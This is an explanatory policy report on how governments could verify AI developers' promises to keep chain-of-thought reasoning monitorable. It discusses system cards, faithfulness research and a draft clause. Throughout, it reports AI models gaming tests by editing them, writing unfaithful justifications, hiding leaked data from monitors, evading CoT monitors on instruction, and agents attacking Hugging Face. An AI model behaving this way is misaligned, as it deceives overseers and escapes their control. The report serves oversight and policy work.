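# Verifying AI reasoning-transparency commitments: what governments could check and how

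## Readable reasoning in AI models and why promises to keep it need checking

A reasoning-transparency commitment is an AI developer's promise to keep its models' written reasoning readable enough for an overseer to monitor. This reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), is the text a reasoning model produces as intermediate steps before it answers or acts. So far, these promises are mostly voluntary and loosely worded. Verifying one means checking, from outside the company or with limited access to it, whether the developer is still keeping its promise.

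### What a chain of thought is and how a monitor reads it

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model how many full shifts a hospital ward can staff in a week if 14 nurses each work four shifts and every shift needs three nurses. The model writes something like "14 × 4 = 56 nurse-shifts; 56 / 3 = 18.67; so 18 full shifts" and then answers 18. The lines before the answer are the CoT. (Many products show the user a rewritten summary in its place. A monitor ideally gets the raw text.)

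A current model could do that sum without writing anything down, but it cannot do much longer problems this way because of the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the computation runs upward through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use results from the layers below it, for this token and for earlier ones. Nothing passes back down, so a model with L layers can do at most L layer-steps in a row before it has to write a token, however long the prompt is. The written token then re-enters at the bottom of the stack, so n tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to roughly n × L steps. Because a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the CoT, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a form of working memory in *Chain of Thought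 Monitorability*.

Even so, people might not be able to read the reasoning, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because training on human writing gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do.

Another reason to read a model's CoT is that it can contain things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, including an intention to cheat. This can happen because reasoning models learn to write long CoTs through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that, in its plain form, rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it.

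A CoT monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the CoT alongside the record of what the model did and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case to a person. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a typical case in which a model working on a software task wrote that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. The edited file alone might have looked like an honest correction. Korbak and colleagues collect other, more explicit examples, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

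METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Reading a model's chain of thought seems to help these monitors a good deal. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that also read the reasoning, and models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor.

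### Legible, faithful and monitorable are different things

Monitorability is what overseers ultimately care about. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. UK AISI's companion post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), defines it more briefly, and in a way that is easier to turn into a test, as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. Both definitions cover more than the CoT, though the CoT supplies much of the evidence.

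Legibility is a narrower term for how easily a human can follow the CoT as language, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. Faithfulness is the degree to which the CoT reflects the computation that produced the answer. Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its internal numerical states and never writes as text. A model that does half its reasoning latently can still write a legible CoT about the other half.

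A CoT can be legible without being faithful. For example, a model might be given a multiple-choice question on drug dosing in a file with a stray note that gives the answer as C. The model picks C because of the note, but its CoT consists of two fluent paragraphs of pharmacology that arrive at C without mentioning the note. A pharmacist could follow every line and still be wrong about why the model chose C.

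Anthropic's researchers ran experiments of this kind in April 2025, planting hints in test questions and checking whether the CoT mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a survey of such research in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

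Those models are now old, and the test is strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026, as Exame also reports, that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. So it would be a mistake to read the Anthropic result as "25% faithful", though a reader still can't assume that fluent reasoning is faithful.

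A fluent CoT may make a monitor worse. In a UK AISI security simulation, according to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. Without the full CoT, it missed 19% of the records containing a violation, and with the full CoT it missed 51%. OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model) doesn't give the number of records or explain the drop in performance, so this is a single result from a sample of unknown size. UK AISI points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's general finding that reading the CoT helps. One possible explanation is that the CoT helps when it reveals an intention but hurts when it supplies a plausible excuse for an action the monitor should have questioned.

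### Why this visibility may not last

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that readable reasoning is useful but fragile. The paper's 41 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, and wrote in a personal capacity. They distinguish tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write it out. Necessity is a much better foundation for oversight, because a model that stopped writing would lose the ability to do the hard tasks, while a change in training can remove a tendency. They think many of the gravest harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's systems without detection, would take hard planning.

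The paper concedes that even when a model needs its CoT to complete a task, dangerous reasoning may not appear there. The model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and leave the incriminating part unwritten. Some dangerous acts also need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust models with high-stakes work. A CoT that shows no sign of misbehavior on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though one that reads "Let's hack" is strong evidence that something is wrong.

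Korbak and colleagues name four routes by which developers could lose the visibility they have:

- Reinforcement learning on a larger scale may pull the CoT away from readable language, since a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the text in good English. Earlier experiments with language models trained on outcomes alone saw this kind of drift.
- Developers may train on the CoT directly, rewarding it for being short, tidy or inoffensive. Optimisation pressure of this kind can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well and reflects less of how it reached its decision.
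- Pressure can also arrive indirectly. The same weights typically produce both the CoT and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the CoT too. If a developer keeps using a monitor to find and patch cheating in its training environments, it may, over many training runs, select for models whose cheating the monitor misses.
- New architectures, looped ones for example, may let models do long reasoning in latent form, with no need to put any of it into words.

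The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called the last of these "probably most worrying". It's also the one a developer can hardly bring about by accident, because somebody has to choose the architecture. Indirect pressure, by contrast, could degrade the reasoning of a company's models without the company intending it or noticing, so a sincere promise wouldn't prevent it.

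The same authors are wary of absolute promises. They think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of training on the CoT could make models substantially safer, and an unconditional pledge not to train on it would rule those out. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if such training greatly improved a model's behaviour.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), a broader survey from UK AISI in May 2026, drew on interviews with 25 experts from developers, government, NGOs and universities and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. It describes four sources of evidence for an overseer: a model's internal activations, its CoT, its external actions and its communication with other AI systems. Taylor et al. rate the CoT as currently the most informative monitoring signal, but one under significant pressure. The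 alternatives look limited, because watching actions alone gives a minimum of oversight where a harmful act is obviously incriminating, and methods that inspect a model's internals aren't mature enough to replace CoT monitoring.

The experts disagreed about whether latent-reasoning architectures will displace today's designs. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely tracked, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

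By the end of 2026, evidence from testing had reduced the need to argue from theory. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on UK AISI's pre-release testing of models and reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reaches a similar view of OpenAI's own work. It uses two indirect measures of how well a model can be monitored through its chain of thought (CoT). These are no-CoT capability, or what a model can do without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability, or how well it can reshape its written reasoning on instruction. Better pretraining and some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data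 could raise controllability. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up.

These measures are proxies, as OpenAI itself stresses. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in some trials, the models with more control over their chain of thought were no better at evading a monitor. Still, OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish an unflattering trend in its own products, and a government tester using different methods found a similar trend.

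### The coordination problem and the monitorability tax

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2025, argue that competition may leave developers little choice but to give up readable reasoning, even though it is useful. A model that reasons in its internal states might perform comparably at lower cost because it doesn't use computation to write out every step. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable designs, but each might drop them for fear that a rival will do so first and undercut it.

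How hard this is to solve depends on the "monitorability tax", which is everything a developer spends or gives up to keep its models monitorable. Part of the tax is the cost of computing. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a relatively small model with a long CoT sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation, which raises costs and slows responses for a company answering millions of queries. The tax also includes the benefits a developer forgoes by not using a more efficient architecture or a training method that would spoil the CoT.

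Delaney and colleagues weigh this cost against the benefit to society of keeping models monitorable, and the comparison determines which kind of coordination could work. If the cost is small, a voluntary agreement between companies may be enough, because each developer would gain little by breaking it and would itself benefit from being able to catch its models cheating.

As the tax grows, a company can win business by quietly switching to less readable reasoning, and goodwill is no longer enough to prevent this. Domestic law can then impose the same burden on every developer in the country, by requiring monitorable reasoning in sufficiently advanced models or by making it a condition of government contracts. But a national rule doesn't bind foreign competitors. If the tax is large enough to drive development abroad, or to make a government fear that its industry will fall behind, the rule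 needs an international agreement to support it. If the tax grows beyond some point, even a treaty would be under constant strain, and the public benefit would have to be very large to justify attempting one.

Nobody outside the leading developers is well placed to measure the tax. A fair measurement would compare two models of similar ability, one with readable reasoning and one without, and few organisations could build both. The tax will also change as architectures improve, so an agreement designed around one year's tax could fail the next year.

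Verification serves a somewhat different purpose at each level. Some developers would keep their models' reasoning readable as long as rivals did the same. They mainly need reassurance, and credible information about those rivals may be enough. A developer that would profit from switching away from readable reasoning, regardless of what its rivals did, needs to expect that it would be caught and penalized. Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for all three kinds of coordination. They advise governments to start building the means of verification before settling on a policy, because those means would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be.

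### Why a promise alone gives little assurance

Existing promises are loosely worded. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, advises in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" All else is rarely equal in a competitive market, so a company could train on its CoTs for a modest gain in performance without clearly going against this advice.

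Tighter wording wouldn't be enough, because the acts that would break the promise take place inside training runs and design decisions that outsiders don't see. The product may look the same afterwards, with CoTs as fluent as before. Published information only partly solves this problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none of them covers all four indicators it proposes. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report regularly on how far their architectures allow latent reasoning, and specifies that someone external should verify the reports.

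The stakes for governments also rose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, with Cullen O'Keefe, 2026) cites this attack, among other incidents, in arguing that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of scrutability. A government relying on a promise alone would have to trust that the developer meant it, still means it now that breaking it has become more profitable, and would notice if training had accidentally made the CoT less readable. Rivals have to trust the same things, and they could lose market share if they are wrong. Even a developer that keeps its promise has no good way to prove this to the competitors whose restraint depends on believing it.

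## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

An evaluator can check a promise only if it specifies what would count as breaking it. Most public statements about readable reasoning are not that specific. The details to look for are a measure, a threshold and a date, because a promise with none of them is compatible with almost any test result.

### What developers have promised so far

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of January 2026 comes closest to an industry-wide position. It recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training CoTs to "look nice", prefer architectures that need a written CoT for long serial reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms and data. Each norm leaves room for exceptions. Developers should report results in model cards "as appropriate", and the norms on training and architecture apply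 only "all else equal". The architecture norm also lapses once researchers can get similar insight by inspecting a model's internal states.

The Forum says that other considerations, such as the possible safety benefits of rewarding good reasoning steps, may override its advice. That is reasonable for research advice, but the brief contains no score, threshold or date that an auditor could hold a company to. The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw CoTs, because public attention might push them to sanitise the text. Anyone checking the reasoning would therefore need private access.

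OpenAI has made a more specific promise, to report monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. It has its own suite of monitorability evaluations to measure this, and the results are due when each model is released, but the promise sets no minimum score. The promise also holds only "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer in our AGI safety strategy", and OpenAI decides when that stops being true. On training, the company says it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on CoTs. An evaluator would have to guess how much pressure counts as strong, and the wording doesn't cover indirect pressure.

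Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes him as ruling out "degradation in our ability to monitor model alignment beyond a certain level". Past that level, he said, OpenAI would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". His statement is unusual because it attaches a consequence to a loss of monitorability, but he didn't say what the level was or how it would be measured. OpenAI released Astra while reporting a substantial decrease in its monitorability. Presumably that decrease did not reach the level, but outsiders can't tell how much further monitorability would have to fall to reach it.

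*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects softer statements about access from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind says it may share raw CoTs where this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture if the information is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, though it warns of leaks. Both statements leave the decision to the company and give no threshold or date.

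The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a firmer deadline. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the code must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, mitigations and external evaluators' findings, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the whole code. The duty as TNW describes it sets no monitorability score, and the samples needn't contain any of the reasoning between input and output. TNW may therefore be too generous in presenting it as a formal channel for the monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues, Pachocki among them, asked developers for in 2025.

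### Five kinds of commitment

"We will keep reasoning monitorable" could mean at least five things, and an evaluator would need different evidence to check each. A developer might be promising to avoid certain architectures or training practices, keep a monitorability score above some level, store and review its models' reasoning, or disclose information about all of these.

Storage and review are easy to forget because they concern what the company does with the text, not the text itself. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face attack if it had been running at the time. A developer could keep every promise about architecture and training and still miss an attack because its monitor was off.

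| Commitment | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: no design that allows long latent reasoning | Design documents that match the model's code; an outside calculation of how much the model can compute without writing | A component that carries reasoning between steps as numbers and not words | Designs are trade secrets, and a conventional design can still produce misleading CoTs |
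| Training practice: no reward or penalty for what the CoT says | Reward code and training logs that agree with what staff say in interviews | A reward calculated from the CoT; a whistleblower's documents | The developer holds nearly all the evidence, and indirect pressure may leave no obvious trace in the code |
| Measured monitorability: a score stays above a set level | An outside evaluator gets the same result from raw CoTs | A monitor misses clearly more harmful acts than it did with an earlier model | The score depends heavily on the test and the monitor |
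| Storage and review: the developer keeps CoTs and monitors them | Logs that tally with usage; records of alerts and of what staff did next; planted cases that reviewers catch | Gaps in the logs; agents running with the monitor off; alerts that nobody opened | A complete archive of uninformative text would pass |
| Disclosure: the developer reports on time and gives access | A dated report with results, methods and limitations; raw CoTs in the evaluator's hands | A missing report; internal results that contradict the published ones | A developer can report a steep decline and still keep the promise |

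Much of the evidence about training practice has to come from people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, with strong precedent, for checking a wide range of claims, including those about development practices. Staff can describe informal decisions that were never logged. They can also be mistaken, loyal to their employer or afraid, so their accounts work better alongside records than in place of them.

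### The five conditions behind CoT monitoring

A commitment can be checkable and still miss the point, if it protects something that oversight doesn't much depend on. Davies and Bearman, in a version of their report updated to cover developments through October 2026, set out five conditions that all have to hold for CoT monitoring to work:

1. The CoT exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
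2. The CoT is in readable human language.
3. The CoT is faithful to the computation that produced the answer.
4. A monitor reading it catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the CoT than it would from the model's actions alone.

Davies and Bearman treat these conditions as links in a chain, because if an early one fails, the later ones no longer matter. If a model stops needing its CoT for hard problems, the remaining text may be easy to read but reveal little. If several measures worsen at once, the earliest broken link shows where monitoring first failed. They don't claim the list is exhaustive, but every failure they found in the research literature breaks at least one link.

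For each condition, they choose something developers should disclose. To show that the CoT exists and is necessary, a developer would give qualified outsiders access to raw CoTs and the relevant architecture specifications. They would need both because a model can produce a CoT without depending on it. For readability, the developer would report an average legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model calibrated against human ratings would assign the scores.

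Checking faithfulness takes a suite of tests rather than a single number, because faithfulness can fail in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then invent reasons for it. It may need to write text to compute the answer, even though the words reflect little of the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, which is called steganography. A test for invented reasons can miss steganography.

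For the last two conditions, the developer would report how many harmful acts escape the monitor and how much the CoT improves detection (the monitoring uplift). Uplift might fall because the CoT has become uninformative, or because monitors have become better at judging actions, which would be good news. A commitment to maintain uplift could therefore penalise a developer for improving its other safeguards.

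### How far outsiders can verify each indicator

Davies and Bearman chose these disclosures from 21 candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, for a maximum total of 25. The dimensions are: how informative the disclosure is, whether there is a validated way to measure it, whether a third party can verify the result without trusting the developer, how easily the developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to it. The third dimension, external verifiability, matters most to a government that has to act on the result.

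| Candidate indicator | External verifiability | Informativeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to raw CoTs | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Legibility | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Faithfulness tests | 4 | 4 to 5 | 19 to 20 |
| Architecture specifications | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Monitor detection rate | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| Monitoring uplift | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Optimisation pressure on the CoT | 1 | 5 | 12 |

Davies and Bearman call optimisation pressure (the bottom row) the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning, but they rate it as impossible for outsiders to verify and highly sensitive for the company. Largely for this reason, they prefer measures that detect poor monitorability directly over measures of its causes. This makes sense for published disclosures, but is less helpful to a government that wants to know whether a company broke a promise about training.

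One candidate outside the final selection would partly avoid the problem. An evaluator could compare a model's faithfulness before and after a stage of training, which would give some idea of the training's effects without revealing the procedure. This candidate scores 3 for external verifiability. The comparison could show that a particular stage reduced faithfulness, but not whether the developer had rewarded the CoT for its content.

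Davies assigned the scores using his own judgment, and Oliver Guest, his co-author on the July version, reviewed them. They also showed the top-scoring indicators to about ten researchers, some from frontier developers, and asked whether the scores seemed reasonable, but nobody else scored the list independently. The rubric defines only 1 and 5, so 2, 3 and 4 have no fixed meaning, as Davies and Guest acknowledge. The gap between raw CoT access (5) and optimisation pressure (1) is therefore much more reliable than the gap between architecture (3) and uplift (2).

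Some of the middle scores are also hard to reconcile. Uplift gets a 2 partly because checking it depends on access to the CoT, but legibility depends on the same access and gets a 4. Even the 5 for raw CoT access assumes that an evaluator can tell raw text from a tidied copy. An evaluator who receives text through the developer's own interface would need to confirm that it is raw, for example by matching a sample against the developer's stored logs.

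### Who has to prove that monitorability has held up

A government could base its rule on a model's design or on a test result. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online forum discussion, one participant leans towards a flat commitment not to train "neuralese" models, which pass their reasoning along as internal numbers instead of words. The alternative is a promise to "achieve sufficient monitorability" by any means the developer chooses. The participant tentatively prefers this promise to no commitment, but thinks the case for a flat ban is stronger while competition between developers is so intense.

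A flat ban leaves less to argue about than a test, because a company under commercial pressure can dispute a test's choice of scenarios, its monitor and the meaning of "sufficient". But a ban would block a latent-reasoning model that researchers had learned to monitor well, and it would not address a conventional model whose CoT was unfaithful.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, safety researchers at Google DeepMind, combine the two approaches in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, they suggest that developers and regulators might limit opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque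 Serial Depth*). Alternatively, a developer that moved away from readable reasoning would have to show that its less transparent system could be monitored just as well. Davies and Bearman add that the essay calls for closer scrutiny of training practices, to make sure they don't encourage opaque chains of thought.

Shah and Dragan's rule would require a developer to show equal monitorability, so unclear test results would count against the developer. Under an ordinary promise, an evaluator with the same results would have found no breach, and the developer could carry on. The rule would therefore give developers a reason to cooperate with testing and to pay for better tests.

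The rule still depends on a fair comparison, and a developer choosing its own tests could probably find some on which its new model did well. The authors also have a commercial interest, at least indirectly. Media reports suggest that Astra uses a looped architecture that lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, although OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A rule that burdened such designs could hold back OpenAI, one of the main rivals of the authors' employer. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but a government adopting the rule should have someone other than a competitor set the tests.

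### Matching the checks to the type of agreement

Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for company agreements, domestic rules and international agreements. The right wording for a commitment depends on which of these it belongs to. Companies that sign a voluntary agreement have no right to inspect one another's training runs, so they would do best to promise things that show up in published results or that an evaluator they all accept can test. Delaney and colleagues recommend publishing monitorability evaluations in system cards regardless of the size of the monitorability tax, and these results would give rivals at least some reassurance.

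A domestic regulator may be able to demand records, question staff and penalise false statements. With those powers, it could realistically enforce a rule about training practice, even though outsiders can't verify compliance from the finished model. It would still need secure places to examine reward code and people who can read it.

An international agreement is harder because the developer's own government may protect it, and neither side will want to show its best model to the other. The wording would have to rely on facts that an inspector could establish without learning how to copy the system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of having an AI system that both sides trust run the evaluations and reveal only the result. This technology doesn't yet exist in a form that rivals could rely on, but governments could start using interviews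 and whistleblowers much sooner.

### Rewriting one promise as a clause

Here is how "we will keep reasoning monitorable" might look as a clause in a domestic rule. The numbers are illustrative, and Model A stands for a named model the developer already has in use.

> Before the developer releases a reasoning model, or lets one act unsupervised on its own systems, an outside evaluator will test it on at least 400 undisclosed cases of harmful behaviour. The evaluator will choose a monitor, give it the model's actions and raw chain of thought, and set it to flag no more than 1% of harmless cases. The evaluator will test Model A in the same way. If the monitor's detection rate for the new model is more than five percentage points below its rate for Model A, the developer will notify the regulator within 14 days. The developer will neither deploy the new model nor train a more capable one until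 the evaluator confirms that the rate has recovered or that other safeguards make up the loss.

The clause covers internal use because a model can cause damage inside or outside the company long before any customer sees it. A clause limited to released products would also let a developer use the models whose reasoning is hardest to read for its most sensitive internal work.

The clause compares every new model with Model A, a fixed baseline, so small losses over several releases count together. If each model scored four points below its predecessor and were compared only with that predecessor, five releases could lose 20 points without ever crossing the five-point margin. With a fixed baseline, the second release would cross it, at eight points down. The developer has to keep Model A runnable so that the evaluator can test it again whenever the tests or the monitor change.

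The measure is the detection rate of a monitor that reads both actions and CoT. Uplift, the increase in detection from adding the CoT, can mislead. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of Model A's harmful acts from actions alone and 90% with the CoT, an uplift of 30 points. For Model B the rates are 85% and 90%, an uplift of five points, and for Model C they are 60% and 75%, an uplift of 15. Model B has the lowest uplift, but an overseer is as safe with B as with A, and clearly less safe with C. The evaluator should report uplift too, because a fall from Model A's level to Model B's would be an early warning that the CoT no longer adds much.

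The false-alarm limit is necessary because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every harmful act but be useless. The clause also has to specify what information the monitor receives. In the UK AISI simulation that Exame describes, giving the monitor the full CoT raised the share of violations it missed by 32 percentage points, so a developer free to choose the setup could move its score by far more than five points without changing the model.

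The evaluator also needs to choose the monitor. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process full CoTs using only OpenAI's models, and that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Davies and Bearman deliberately avoid prescribing particular tests, so that developers can adopt better ones and have less opportunity to optimise for a known benchmark. A clause with a numerical margin can't be that flexible, because a score is meaningful only on a fixed test. Keeping the test cases secret is a reasonable compromise. According to Cadena 3, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly proposes in another of the institute's essays that a US-led standards body eventually write its own tests and withhold them from developers.

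The five-point margin allows for chance. If a monitor catches a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 90% and n at 400, this is 1.5 points, and the difference between two such results has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Two equally monitorable models would then differ by more than five points in the wrong direction in about one in a hundred comparisons. With 100 cases for each model, this would happen in about one in eight comparisons, which is too often to justify stopping a release. A larger test allows a tighter margin but costs more to build. Near-duplicate cases add less information than the formula assumes.

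Under the clause, the developer must delay each release, pay to keep an old model available and accept the risk of showing raw CoTs to outsiders. The halt on deployment and training is the heaviest burden, though it closely matches what Pachocki said OpenAI would do anyway.

### Telling a breach from a decline nobody chose

Suppose a new model scores 78% against Model A's 90%. The developer must notify the regulator and stop, and nobody has to prove the developer's motives first. The developer would breach this clause by concealing the score or deploying the model anyway, but not by getting a low score.

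Whether the developer broke another promise depends on what caused the decline. If the developer had promised not to train on CoT content, but its reward code penalised CoTs that mentioned cheating, it broke its promise about training practice. If the only relevant change was a longer run of reinforcement learning on correct answers, the model's reasoning may have drifted without anyone choosing or expecting it. The developer would then have to fix the problem but would not be guilty of misconduct.

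Many real cases will probably fall between these. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's own researchers link the loss of transparency in the company's models partly to efforts to save computation. A company that adopts an architecture to save computation has chosen that architecture, even if it didn't want the resulting loss of readability. Shah and Dragan's rule is useful here because it replaces a question about intention with one about procedure, namely whether the developer showed, before switching, that monitorability had held up.

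A developer could also breach its commitment without any measured decline. It might secretly train a model's CoT to look innocent, and the model might still score 90%, the same as Model A. The breach could be serious, because such training can teach a model to hide exactly what the monitor is looking for. A government that relied on the score alone would not detect it, so the clause needs to be paired with a separate promise about training practice.

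Fault will often be hard to prove because outsiders cannot reliably verify optimisation pressure. The duty to stop should therefore depend only on the score, and fines or other penalties should apply only when records or testimony show that the developer broke a rule. The developer should also have to keep the reward code and saved copies of each covered model from before and after each major training stage. Otherwise it could discard the evidence and call any decline an accident.

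## Reading system cards and other published reports

Most people who want to check a developer's promise have only the documents the developer publishes, mainly the system card. A careful reader can often learn from a system card whether the developer's own tests show a decline in monitorability, and whether the summary is more reassuring than the results.

### A procedure for working from public documents

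1. Save a dated copy of every document about the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and OpenAI revised it on three later dates that month. One revision renamed a measure and removed a comparison plot. The change log mentions both, but only a reader with the old copy can see what the plot showed.
2. Find every claim that bears on monitoring. Searching for "monitorability" isn't enough, because relevant results also appear under controllability, legibility, faithfulness, stealth and evaluation awareness.
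3. For each claim, write down the exact model and its reasoning setting, the test, the number of cases, and whether anyone told the model to hide something. Record which monitor the developer used and what that monitor could read.
4. Compare the result with the previous model's, but only where all those details match. Take the older model's score from the new card if possible. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of earlier models and so may differ from the figures it published at launch.
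5. List what is missing, measured against the developer's own promises and the five indicators that Davies and Bearman propose.

The model version matters because general statements go out of date quickly. Before Astra's release, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" in a post on controllability. A reviewer would be wrong to apply that description to Astra.

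### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first tested Astra without asking it to hide anything. After Astra did a task, a monitor (the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol) answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor identifies with the share of negative cases it clears, so it isn't a detection rate.

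Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from the CoT alone at most CoT lengths. It was also generally harder to monitor from the CoT and actions together, though easier from actions alone. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in CoT monitorability to Astra's shorter CoTs, some of them empty or nearly empty, which leave out evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. In one test where it remained, researchers changed some health questions in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its CoTs gave reasons that looked independent of the change.

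The improvement in monitorability from actions alone is less encouraging than it looks. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics, image metadata and captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. As OpenAI points out, Astra got the better monitorability score because it was worse at hiding the leak, which a reviewer who copied only the average would miss.

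The change in CoT controllability was larger. OpenAI used a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the CoT, such as writing only in lowercase. When its CoT was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one example, the researchers asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its CoT and still answered correctly.

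These percentages cover only the question-answering sets, not all 13,000 tasks. OpenAI explained that results on these sets correlate closely with those on the full suite. The sets it left out cover tool use and software engineering, which are closer to the work where an overseer most needs a monitor. The accompanying text also doesn't give the number of CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens.

OpenAI matched CoTs by length because longer ones are harder to control. This is the right way to compare the models' abilities, but the gap between them is probably wider in normal use, because Astra tends to write shorter CoTs than Sol at the same reasoning setting.

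UK AISI ran separate tests before release, and OpenAI included the results in the card.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: followed an instruction about the CoT (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| UK AISI: followed an instruction about the CoT | 93% | 48% |
| UK AISI: length of maths problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without a CoT | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
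| OpenAI: share of deliberately failed questions caught by a CoT-only monitor after the model was told to evade it | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |

The two controllability tests gave very different scores for the same models, so 60.9% and 93% can't be treated as the ends of a range. But both tests show a large rise from Sol to Astra, and the rise is better supported than either number. UK AISI had limited time, and it warned that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training. It couldn't complete its agentic tests of Astra, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

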